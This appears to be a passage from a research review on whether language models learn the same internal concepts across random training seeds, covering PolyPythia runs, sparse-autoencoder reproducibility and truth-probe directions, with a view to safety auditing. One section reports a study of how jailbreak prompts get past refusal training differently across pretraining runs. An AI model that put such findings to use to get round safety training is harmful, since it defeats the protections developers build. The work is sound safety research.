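*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 50 pretraining runs that is the main public resource for language models. The set extends Pythia, a family of open models for studying training, to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed sets the starting weights and how the training text is shuffled into batches. Each run has 154 saved checkpoints, so researchers can see when the runs diverge.

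With few exceptions, models of the same size improved at the same stages of training and reached similar accuracy. However, they often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On two sets of science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. The researchers suspect the early peak arose because all the models began with the same wrong default answer. If chance agreement is 25%, as for random guesses among four options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time.

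Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes for seven properties, ranging from parts of speech and grammatical structure to sentiment and topic. This is one of the few experiments to cover both simpler and more abstract properties while varying only the seed. They report that the results were stable across seeds and do not single out sentiment or topic as less stable than grammar. But they trained new probes for each model, so the results show only that the information is present in every run, which is the weakest sense of sharing. They compared probe directions only between successive checkpoints of the same run, so the experiment does not show whether the direction for sentiment matches across seeds as well as the direction for nouns does.

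Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at the largest size, had sudden spikes in training loss followed by poor accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to summaries of the weights, such as their average size and variance, and found that these runs had deviated from the usual pattern of training long before their scores dropped. They could also identify the two runs using summaries from smaller models, but only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late to save much computation.

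These outliers can distort comparisons between seeds. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) follows social bias through 40 checkpoints of all ten models with 410 million parameters, including both failed runs. Differences among the models could therefore partly reflect unstable runs, which a developer would normally notice and restart.

Social bias is closer to a safety property than grammar is. Van der Wal and colleagues found that gender bias scores varied widely between seeds, but they suspect the tests are unreliable, since some are small or contain badly written questions. They may well be right, because unreliable tests would produce the same variation. Splitting each test in half and checking whether the same seeds look biased on both halves would help settle the question.

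### Which predictions converge

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds at each size to study which predictions vary. They measured disagreement with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If two runs give the next token *s* the probabilities *p*(*s*) and *q*(*s*), the divergence is

KL = Σ *p*(*s*) × log [*p*(*s*) ÷ *q*(*s*)]

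where the sum covers every possible token. It is zero when the runs make identical predictions. If one run gives "he" and "she" a probability of 0.5 each, and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.51.

Training went through four phases:

1. Until about step 16, every model gave all tokens roughly equal probability, so the seeds barely differed.
2. From step 16 to 256, the seeds quickly became more alike as they learned how common each token is.
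3. From step 256 to about 2,000, they quickly diverged as they began to use context.
4. After that, they slowly became more alike again. This phase began as the models became better at using earlier text to predict later text.

The models' predictions of real text improved throughout, even while the seeds were moving apart from one another. Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun. The five seeds include seed 3, one of the failed runs at 410 million parameters, so the largest models might have agreed even more without it. If the trend continues, today's much larger models should agree more than these do, but results from models of 14 million to 410 million parameters are weak evidence for that prediction.

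Agreement was uneven across words. Seeds agreed more about common tokens than rare ones, and more about function words, such as determiners and prepositions, than about content words, such as nouns and verbs. On rare tokens, the finished models disagreed more than they had before training. Since function words are also common, Fehlauer and colleagues fitted a regression to separate the two influences:

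agreement ≈ *α* × log(frequency) + effect of the token's word class + effect of the previous token's word class + effect of model size

Agreement here is negative KL divergence. From about step 256, *α* was roughly 0.05. If the logarithm is natural, a token 100 times as common as another of the same class would have a KL divergence about 0.05 × 4.6 = 0.23 lower. That is substantial, since tokens in the middle of the ranking had a divergence of about 0.41. Fehlauer and colleagues say the regression also supports their results for word class, so frequency doesn't seem to explain the whole gap between function and content words.

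This supports the argument that frequency drives convergence, but it provides little evidence about abstraction, because a regression on word class treats "table" and "justice" alike as nouns. Content words also tend to have more plausible alternatives. Dozens of nouns would fit after "she opened the", so two models can disagree more there than after "she went to". Fehlauer and colleagues found very strong agreement on tokens that the models could predict almost with certainty, but they left predictability out of the regression. The test used 4,662 English tokens and compared only outputs, and two runs could give the word "lied" the same probability without representing lying in the same way.

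### Neurons, attention heads and overall layout

Stricter tests involve looking for matching parts inside the networks. Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 by correlating every neuron in one copy with every neuron in another over 100 million tokens. Only 1–5% of neurons were universal, meaning they consistently responded to the same inputs across copies. A different ordering of neurons can't explain the low figure, because the search covered all possible pairs. A rotation of the activations passed between layers doesn't explain it either, since each neuron applies its own nonlinear function and so can't be freely mixed with its neighbours. Most neurons therefore have no single counterpart, though a group of neurons in one copy might still do the same job as a group in another.

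*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that universal neurons appear early in training and become more common as it continues, especially in deeper layers. Over 80% of them remained universal at later checkpoints, and removing them made predictions significantly worse. The increase in deeper layers is another reason to doubt that a network's later layers always vary the most between training runs.

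Matching dictionary features is easier than matching neurons, because researchers can rotate the activations first. McCann applied one SAE to different seeds of Pythia-70m and measured how well each feature's responses correlated between seeds. The average correlation was close to zero without a rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 with one, depending on the layer. The SAE reconstructed the rotated activations well, so a rotation can match most of the variation in two networks' activations and still match many individual features poorly. McCann doesn't report whether the poorly matched features were more abstract.

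The higher-level organisation of a network can be much more consistent. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied four seeds of a tiny model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. They estimated how small changes to each head's weights would affect the prediction of each token, compared with predictions overall. This gave each token 16 numbers, one per head, which they projected onto a two-dimensional map.

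The four maps looked very similar. Word endings, numbers, brackets and spaces occupied similar regions in each, but the heads responsible differed. All four seeds had heads that specialised in induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, but two seeds had two such heads and the others had one. The position of a head within its layer is arbitrary, but the number of heads performing a function is a real difference between the runs. The maps also developed differently. In only two of the seeds, spaces that followed other spaces temporarily split away from the main body.

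The similarity between the maps is less surprising given that a single dimension accounted for 95% of the variance in the seed that Wang and colleagues analysed most closely. This dimension reflects whether the heads in general make a token more or less likely, so seeds could match on it while differing in many other ways. Wang and colleagues labelled only low-level patterns, and the experiment doesn't show whether abstract concepts would have such a consistent layout.

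*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares heads across seeds using the scores that a head assigns to each pair of tokens in a text. Researchers can compare these scores between two models without first aligning the models' coordinates.

### Equal scores, different rules

An older experiment with BERT offers better support for the hypothesis. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second.

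*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among these models, one that used grammatical structure and one that relied on something like counting shared words. Other researchers had found that the groups also occupy separate regions of weight space. A path along which the loss stays low can connect two models in the same group, but not two models in different groups.

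Shared words are a low-level cue, and who did what to whom is an abstract one. Models could do well on the standard test with either cue, and chance determined which one a model came to depend on. Something similar could happen when developers train a model to refuse harmful requests. One run might learn to judge the user's intent and another to react to alarming words, and both would score equally on any test where harmful intent and alarming words occur together.

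But the BERT models all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in fine-tuning, so they had already learned the same things about grammar. The experiment shows that models fine-tuned with different seeds can differ in whether they use an abstract property, which doesn't imply that they represent it differently.

### Refusal across pretraining runs

The closest test of a safety property across pretraining seeds used jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's training to refuse. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 pretrained models of 1 billion parameters, with three seeds for each of 25 selections of training data. They gave each model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each of these answered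 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an automatic classifier judged whether each answer was a refusal.

The researchers calculated how often each prompt got past each model, then correlated these rates between pairs of models. Because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, they applied Spearman's correction, estimating reliability by comparing odd-numbered and even-numbered answers.

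| What the two models have in common | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data and seed, but separate pretraining runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, but different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor seed | 0.779 |

Repeating the safety training barely changed the correlation. A new pretraining run lowered it by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The data mattered more for a model's overall failure rate, accounting for 49% of the variance, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the safety training.

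The second row comes from repeating one run with its original seed. With different seeds, the figure for that run was 0.814. The repeats should have been identical, but graphics processors don't always carry out calculations the same way, and tiny discrepancies can grow during training. In a separate experiment, sharing only the starting weights or only the order of the data had no detectable effect. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result for subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits by training on its seemingly unrelated output. Traits transferred between a Pythia model and a rerun with the same seed only about as well as between models that had the same starting weights but were trained on the data in a different order. An auditor therefore can't rely on fixing the seed to reproduce a network or its internal concepts.

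Chang and colleagues also analysed 1,212 prompts that each combined one of 91 attack templates with one of 300 harmful requests. They subtracted the average effect of each template and each request to isolate what was specific to each combination. Models from the same pretraining run correlated more strongly than models from different runs, and the subtraction widened this gap from 0.210 to 0.525. Runs evidently share some general tendencies about which templates work and which requests are hard to refuse, but differ much more in their responses to particular combinations. Mehrer and colleagues found a similar contrast in image networks, where category centres matched well across networks but individual images matched poorly.

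The automatic classifier made many mistakes, mostly by counting refusals as failures to refuse. A correction based on human labels lowered the estimated average failure rate from 53% to 28%. The main result doesn't seem to depend on these errors. When people labelled 1,200 answers from four models, the uncorrected correlation was still higher within a pretraining run (0.635) than between runs (0.479).

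The difference between 0.984 and 0.811 is large enough to matter for safety testing. The template that worked best against one model also worked best against its partner in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs with different seeds. A developer who pretrains a model again would need to repeat the search for its weaknesses.

However, the experiment is limited as evidence for the hypothesis because it has no comparison with low-level behaviour. It also doesn't show that the runs have different concepts of harm. Two models could recognise a request as harmful in the same way but differ in how readily that recognition leads to a refusal. An appendix compares the internal mechanism of refusal across the runs, which Chang and colleagues say nobody had done before for models trained on the same data, but their main findings are about behaviour.

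### Why the direct test is missing

No published study seems to have compared internal representations of honesty, harm or intent across pretraining runs that differ only in seed. McCann came closest, using concept vectors for sentiment, the size of numbers and a preference between names in a sentence, each built from 20 examples per side. Without a rotation, vectors from one seed of Pythia-70m changed the predictions of other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as its own. These changes were measured by KL divergence, which measures how far predictions move but not whether they move in the intended direction, so the larger effect on other seeds is a sign of disruption rather than successful transfer.

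The available models make a better test difficult. The PolyPythias are small, and at every size they perform at chance on WinoGrande and WSC, two tests that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Models that fail at this may have only a crude concept of intent. A probe for deception might then detect words associated with lying, such as "fraud" and "fake". If the probe's results agreed across seeds, the models might share only that low-level substitute, and if they differed, the concept might not have formed yet.

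These are also base models, which have not been trained to refuse requests or to be honest with users. Researchers can add that training, but the result will depend on the method they choose. The sample is also smaller than the 45 pairs from ten runs suggest, because two failed runs would affect 17 of those pairs. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that a separate group of PolyPythias, released as varying only the starting weights, varies neither those weights nor the order of the data. A researcher who treated them as independent runs could greatly overestimate how well seeds agree.

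Retraining larger models takes a lot of computing time. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters, using about 15,000 GPU-hours each on Nvidia A100s. According to van der Wal and colleagues, the project's checkpoints were not public as of 2025.

The models that Chang and colleagues released may now be the best ones for testing this. A researcher could compare probes for harm, honesty and several low-level features across the three pretraining runs on each selection of data, after mapping between the runs and correcting for noise. Pairs of models from the same pretraining run would show how much agreement to expect when only the safety training is repeated. Three seeds give three pairs per selection, so the 25 selections give 75 pairs, enough to see whether any gap between abstract concepts and low-level features recurs. A model with 1 billion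 parameters may be too small to represent intent clearly, so harm would be a better concept to start with.

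## Sparse dictionaries retrained on the same model

Retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes far less compute than retraining the language model it describes, so researchers have done it many more times. In these experiments, the model stays fixed and only the seed for SAE training changes. Any differences between the resulting dictionaries therefore come from the SAEs and show how reliably they find each kind of feature. An auditor who finds that dictionaries from two models represent honesty differently would first need to ask how much two dictionaries from the same model would differ.

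### Matching the entries of two dictionaries

An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how strongly each dictionary feature fires on an activation, and a decoder, which reconstructs the activation by adding up the features' directions, weighted by those strengths. SAEs trained on the same model use the same coordinates, so researchers can compare their directions without fitting a rotation first. They usually measure similarity with cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones.

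The order of the entries is arbitrary, so researchers also have to work out which ones correspond. Pairing each feature with its nearest neighbour can assign two features to one counterpart. Suppose, as an invented example, that dictionaries A and B have two features each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Both of A's features are closest to B1. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.00, whereas pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.65. A real dictionary has too many possible pairings to check them all, since even 15 features can be paired in 1.3 trillion ways.

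The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without checking every possible one. It first converts each similarity to a distance, here 1 minus the similarity, which gives the rows (0.10, 0.20) and (0.15, 0.90). Subtracting the smallest value in each row leaves (0, 0.10) and (0, 0.75). Subtracting the smallest value in each column leaves (0, 0) and (0, 0.65). Each subtraction lowers the total distance of every complete pairing by the same amount, so it doesn't change which pairing is best. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 now gives a total of zero, the lowest possible, so this pairing is the best. Larger tables usually need further adjustments of the same kind.

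Researchers commonly count two features as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees. This is well above chance: in a model with 768 numbers per activation, the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others would typically be around 0.15. Average similarities are easier to misread. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that briefly trained SAEs can seem fully trained, judged by reconstruction, while their directions match barely better than random ones. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note in *Ablating Archetypes* that if a model's activations all lie far from zero on the same side, any two directions near their average look alike. They found that typical activations in Pythia 160M had an average cosine of 0.362 with one another, which fell to 0.002 once they subtracted the mean.

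### How much two runs have in common

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one component of Pythia 160M. Both received the same text in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. A feature counted as shared only if it matched the same feature in the other SAE by both encoder direction and decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30%.

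The share of unmatched features fell slowly as the number of runs grew. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this trend better than one that falls to zero, so some features might never recur no matter how many runs were added.

An unmatched feature can still be meaningful. One had a cosine similarity of just 0.10 with its assigned counterpart in the other dictionary, yet it responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly accurately where the feature fired. A single dictionary can therefore miss properties that the model represents.

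The Llama and Pythia figures come from different models as well as dictionaries of different sizes. But when Paulo and Belrose changed only the dictionary size on Pythia, larger dictionaries still agreed less, as in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features a model truly uses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They made artificial data from a known set of features, so they could compare each dictionary with the true features as well as with other runs. A dictionary of 160 entries recovered 80 true features well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but separate runs agreed with each other at only 0.77. Because there were more entries than features, several entries could represent the same feature, and the seed affected which ones did.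 A dictionary of 80 entries for 800 true features had lower recovery (0.75) and lower agreement between runs (0.60), because it had to leave most of the features out. A dictionary can therefore be too small for good agreement as well as too large.

On Pythia 160M, Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features. This average isn't directly comparable with 42%, which is a share of features above a threshold, and it comes from the training settings that gave the highest agreement. Still, about 83% of their pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so their runs seem to have been more alike. They used half as many features and a different part of the model. They also asked a language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how similar the explanations of matched features were. The ratings averaged 8.28 for the closest pairs and 1.71 for the most distant, so similar directions usually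 had similar meanings.

### Stable and unstable features

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment of this kind in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which at most 64 could fire on any one activation. All 96 received the same billion tokens in the same order. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Dividing that count by 95 estimates the probability that the feature reappears in a new run.

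The average was about 0.75, but the distribution had distinct peaks at both ends. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at around 8%.

The researchers had a language model, Qwen3-32B, explain each feature from passages that activated it. They then counted certain words in the explanations:

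| Word in the explanation | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| "letter" | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| "expression" | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 6.0% |

A typical unstable feature responded to words beginning with "Tor" or "Tro". Stable features included ones for reflexive pronouns and for references to something mentioned earlier. GPT-5 was shown 100 feature explanations labelled stable or unstable, and then correctly classified 88 of another 100.

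This runs against the hypothesis, which predicts that low-level features are more consistent. But the model never changed, so the result doesn't show that low-level features vary more between models. It suggests that SAEs measure spelling less reliably than they measure broader patterns. If so, comparing two models through separate dictionaries would understate how well their low-level features agree. This may partly explain why Lan and colleagues found poor matches across models for features that respond to punctuation.

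Depth had a similar effect in some models. In GPT-2, 21.9% of features were unstable at layer 4, 8.0% at layer 7 and 3.1% at layer 10. The same trend appeared in Gemma-2 2B, but not consistently in Pythia. In retrained image networks, by contrast, the late layers agreed less than the early ones, but that result concerned the networks themselves rather than sparse dictionaries trained on them.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found mixed evidence for the claim that larger dictionaries agree less. When they enlarged the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features fell from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia.

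### Whether abstraction explains the difference

Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. If features for particular spellings are also rarer, frequency alone could explain the whole pattern. Song and colleagues found that agreement rises with frequency, from an average cosine similarity of 0.514 for the rarest features to 0.964 for the most common.

However, the difference in average firing rates, 1,800 versus 4,400 times per million tokens, looks too small to explain such a sharp split. Both rates fall within a single band in Song and colleagues' results, 1,200 to 26,700 times per million, where the average cosine was 0.888. If GPT-2 behaves similarly, typical features at either rate should recur fairly often. Firing rate also doesn't consistently predict recurrence. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest features tended to have no counterparts,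 but that many unmatched features fired more often than features present in all nine runs.

This doesn't rule out frequency, because a few very common features could raise the average of a group whose typical member is rare. Comparing the explanations of stable and unstable features that fire equally often would settle it. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed for frequency only when they tested how much the features matter, by deleting four unstable features for every stable one. Deleting the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more.

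The machine-written explanations are a more serious weakness. One says that an unstable feature responds to partial words with double letters in the middle, but the examples include "Phys", "feat" and "iodin", which have none. When a feature has no clear meaning, the explaining model may describe letters instead. Explanations that mention substrings would then be a symptom of instability rather than evidence that low-level features are unstable.

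The researchers kept only explanations that let a language model predict with more than 70% accuracy whether the feature fired in a passage. This is a weak filter. From the paper's description, 12 of the 14 passages in each test were apparently chosen because the feature fires there, so always answering "yes" would score 86%. Explanations also scored well for SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, although few of those SAEs' features were stable. Counts of the tokens that activate each feature provide some independent support, because unstable features were concentrated on narrower sets of tokens, but a stable feature for one common word also has a narrow set.

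Even if the explanations are accurate, a feature for a phrase is much less abstract than a feature for honesty. A feature for "no longer" counts as low-level here because everything that activates it contains nearly the same words. One of the stable examples responds to words that start with the letter L. Others are more abstract, such as a feature for words that express uncertainty. One responds to "so as to" and similar constructions that indicate purpose or intent, but a text can reveal someone's intent without such wording. None of the published examples concerns honesty or deception. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that SAEs recover general patterns of language more reliably than fragments of words, but very little evidence about safety concepts.

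### Different directions in the same space

A feature can fail to reappear even when the new dictionary represents the same information. Imagine a flat plane inside activation space. Dictionary A covers it with three arrows of length 1, pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Dictionary B's three arrows point at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every arrow in A is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in B, so the best cosine is 0.5 and none of them match. Yet either set can reach any point in the plane by adding positive amounts of two arrows at most. For example, the point (1, 0) is A's first arrow, and B can reach it by adding two of its own:

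(0.5, 0.87) + (0.5, −0.87) = (1, 0)

The two dictionaries have different axes for the same plane. If activations are spread evenly around the plane, neither set of axes is better, and which one a dictionary learns depends on the seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on 32-dimensional artificial data with 80 features that pointed in all directions and 20 that lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but each feature they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This fits a theorem that Song and colleagues use, which guarantees that dictionaries will agree only if different sparse combinations of features always produce different activations. That condition fails when 20 features lie in one plane, because many combinations of them produce the same activation.

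In GPT-2, the unstable features were spread over effectively 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. The main dimensions of one dictionary's unstable features also captured another dictionary's unstable features well. This is partly expected, since a random 500-dimensional space would contain, on average, 65% of the squared length of any direction. A classifier trained to distinguish unstable features from the rest by their directions alone provides better evidence. It worked almost as well on a new dictionary as on the one used to train it, so the unstable features tend to lie in the same region each time. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature comes from a choice of axes.

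Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an extreme case. In many language models, a few enormous values make activations vary mostly along one direction, which accounts for up to 99.9% of the variance. SAEs often build this direction from several partly aligned features whose other components cancel, as B's two arrows do, and each run uses a different set. Deleting one of these features upsets the cancellation and badly disrupts the model, which makes the feature look very important. In five models, 43 to 48 of the 50 features that looked most important failed to recur in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 chosen at random.

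Across all features, Delisle and Tan found a weak tendency for important ones to recur more, consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features matter more. The features that seem to contradict this make up only about 1% of a dictionary. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models, but agreement across whole dictionaries hardly changed in most models.

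They also compared the spaces spanned by features aligned with the dominant direction, using a score that equals 1 when the spaces are identical. In GPT-2 the score was 0.683, not far above the 0.592 expected by chance. In Pythia 6.9B, where the spaces were small relative to the whole, it was 0.274, compared with 0.029 expected by chance. Some models therefore do have shared spaces, but a high score can only be interpreted relative to the chance level.

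Some concepts may need several features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes concepts that occupy a curved surface in activation space. An SAE can represent such a surface with a small group of features that together span it, or with many features that each cover one patch. If a safety concept has this form, an auditor who looks for one matching feature in each dictionary might wrongly conclude that one dictionary lacks the concept.

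### How the type of SAE affects agreement

Much of the disagreement depends on how an SAE keeps its features sparse. A TopK SAE allows a fixed number to fire, such as 64, and sets no price on how strongly they do. An L1 SAE instead penalises the total strength of all the features that fire. In the example of the plane, A reaches the point (1, 0) with a total strength of 1 and B needs 2, so the penalty favours A's solution in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2, including JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold for firing:

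| Type of SAE | Features firing | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The L1 version was much more consistent but reconstructed activations less accurately. Song and colleagues instead found that TopK dictionaries agreed more than L1 ones. Brzozowski and Chung note that the conflict may partly be due to differences between the experiments in how many features never fire. Such features are barely trained, so they are unlikely to match.

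The trade-off between agreement and accuracy may be avoidable. Delisle and Tan added a strength penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and raised agreement among the 50 most important features from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. Agreement across the whole dictionary rose less, from 45.8% to 57.3%. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) tied each feature's encoder direction more closely to its decoder direction, which improved both agreement and reconstruction. Since the model was the same throughout, these gains confirm that a good part of the original disagreement came from the SAEs.

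High agreement between runs can also be an artefact of starting them from the same point. Archetypal SAEs, which build each feature as a mixture of typical activations, had seemed unusually stable. Brzozowski and Chung showed in *Ablating Archetypes* that all the runs had begun with identical decoder directions, so they agreed perfectly before training started. Archetypal SAEs converged more slowly than ordinary ones when given different random starts. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs, because its developers told them that every SAE in it started from the same seed.

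### A small dictionary of reasoning steps

One dictionary of fairly abstract features was highly consistent across seeds. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) wanted a short list of the kinds of step that reasoning models take, such as checking an intermediate result or backtracking. They averaged a model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning and trained an SAE with only 15 features on the averages. They retrained it with five seeds and matched the features of every pair of runs with the Hungarian algorithm. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.886.

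These steps count as abstract because a model can check a sum or a proof in different words. The result shows that an SAE can find abstract features reliably, but not that it finds them reliably because they are abstract. Small dictionaries tend to agree more across retrainings whatever they contain, and averaging over a sentence removes much of the detail about individual words. A 15-feature dictionary of low-level properties, trained on the same sentences, would be a useful comparison.

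### Building one dictionary from many runs

Gerasimov and colleagues also used the differences between runs to build a better dictionary. They pooled the features from several SAEs and dropped any with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool. They then estimated how often each remaining feature reappeared across the runs, kept the 16,384 most reproducible, and briefly trained the resulting SAE on about 2 million tokens.

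The new dictionary reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features, even when the pool came from a modest number of runs. Explanations of its features were slightly more accurate (0.850 against 0.818), and its individual features classified texts slightly better (0.673 against 0.656). It did slightly worse on two tests of whether researchers can remove one concept without disturbing others. A dictionary built from the least reproducible features reconstructed activations much less well. But during the final training, some features drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions hold information the SAE can use.

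A pooled dictionary gives an auditor features that don't depend on a single random seed, but it requires training several SAEs. Choosing features by how often they recur could also discard a rare but important one. The feature for Supreme Court citations had a clear meaning but no good match in the other run, and the same could be true of a feature for an unusual form of deception. It would be safer to keep the discarded features and check them separately for relevance to safety.

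## Whether honesty, harm and intent are single concepts within one model

Two dictionaries from one model can differ because of the SAE's seed. Concept vectors and probes from one model can also differ because they were built from different examples. A researcher could build an "honesty" vector from true and false statements, from right and wrong answers, or from sincere and deceptive emails. If the model represents these contrasts separately, the vectors will differ. A difference between the honesty vectors of two training runs could then mean only that they mix the same narrower concepts in different proportions.

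### Truth, belief and the intention to mislead

Honesty depends on belief and intention as well as truth. A witness who misremembers a date says something false without lying, while a witness who believes the date was Monday but says Tuesday to protect a friend is trying to deceive the court, even if Tuesday happens to be right. Many of the datasets used to find "truth directions" in language models label only whether a statement is true, so the labels match the model's beliefs only where those beliefs are correct, and they don't capture intention.

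In 2024, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported a truth direction that generalised across topics and sentence structures. Other researchers found that truth classifiers failed on negated statements. Lennart Bürger and colleagues traced this failure to a mixture of two directions, one that separates true from false statements however they are worded and another that reverses when the statement contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of both.

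The proportions of this mixture change with depth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes classified these statements almost perfectly from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 they got nearly all negated statements wrong. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with "not" explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, and the general direction explained about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, which Bürger's team had analysed, and the general direction was dominant by the middle layers. If this transition happens a few layers later in one training run than in another, comparing the runs at layer 12 would make their concepts of truth look more different than they are.

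A probe's direction also depends on the prompt. For simple facts, probes trained on bare statements were almost perpendicular to probes trained on the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?", although different wordings of the question gave similar probes. Probes also transferred poorly to harder tasks. Poulis and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained for that task scored 0.82.

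Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, studied a different property, whether the model's own answer is correct. They trained a probe on each of seven datasets, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5 and transferred poorly, though the probes for two sets of general-knowledge questions had a similarity above 0.7 and transferred well. Training on six datasets didn't produce a good probe for the seventh. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports lower similarities, with no pair of probes above 0.31 across three kinds of question in five models.

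Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and specific truth directions coexist. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but nearly failed (about 0.55) on two unusual kinds of lie. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them.

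The joint probe's success is weaker evidence for a general concept than it seems. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and truth changes only the first in trivia and only the second in emails. The probe (1, 0) works only for trivia and (0, 1) only for emails, but (1, 1) works for both, even though they share no truth direction. Azizian and colleagues found that adding separately trained probes together worked about as well as training one jointly, which is consistent with this. Ying and colleagues also suggest that their general direction may be a sum of specific ones, which would explain why steering with it made factual answers slightly worse while most specific directions improved them. Summing can't explain the transfer among their five kinds of truth, however, because each of those probes was trained on only one kind. The model therefore seems to have a fairly general representation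 of whether ordinary claims are true.

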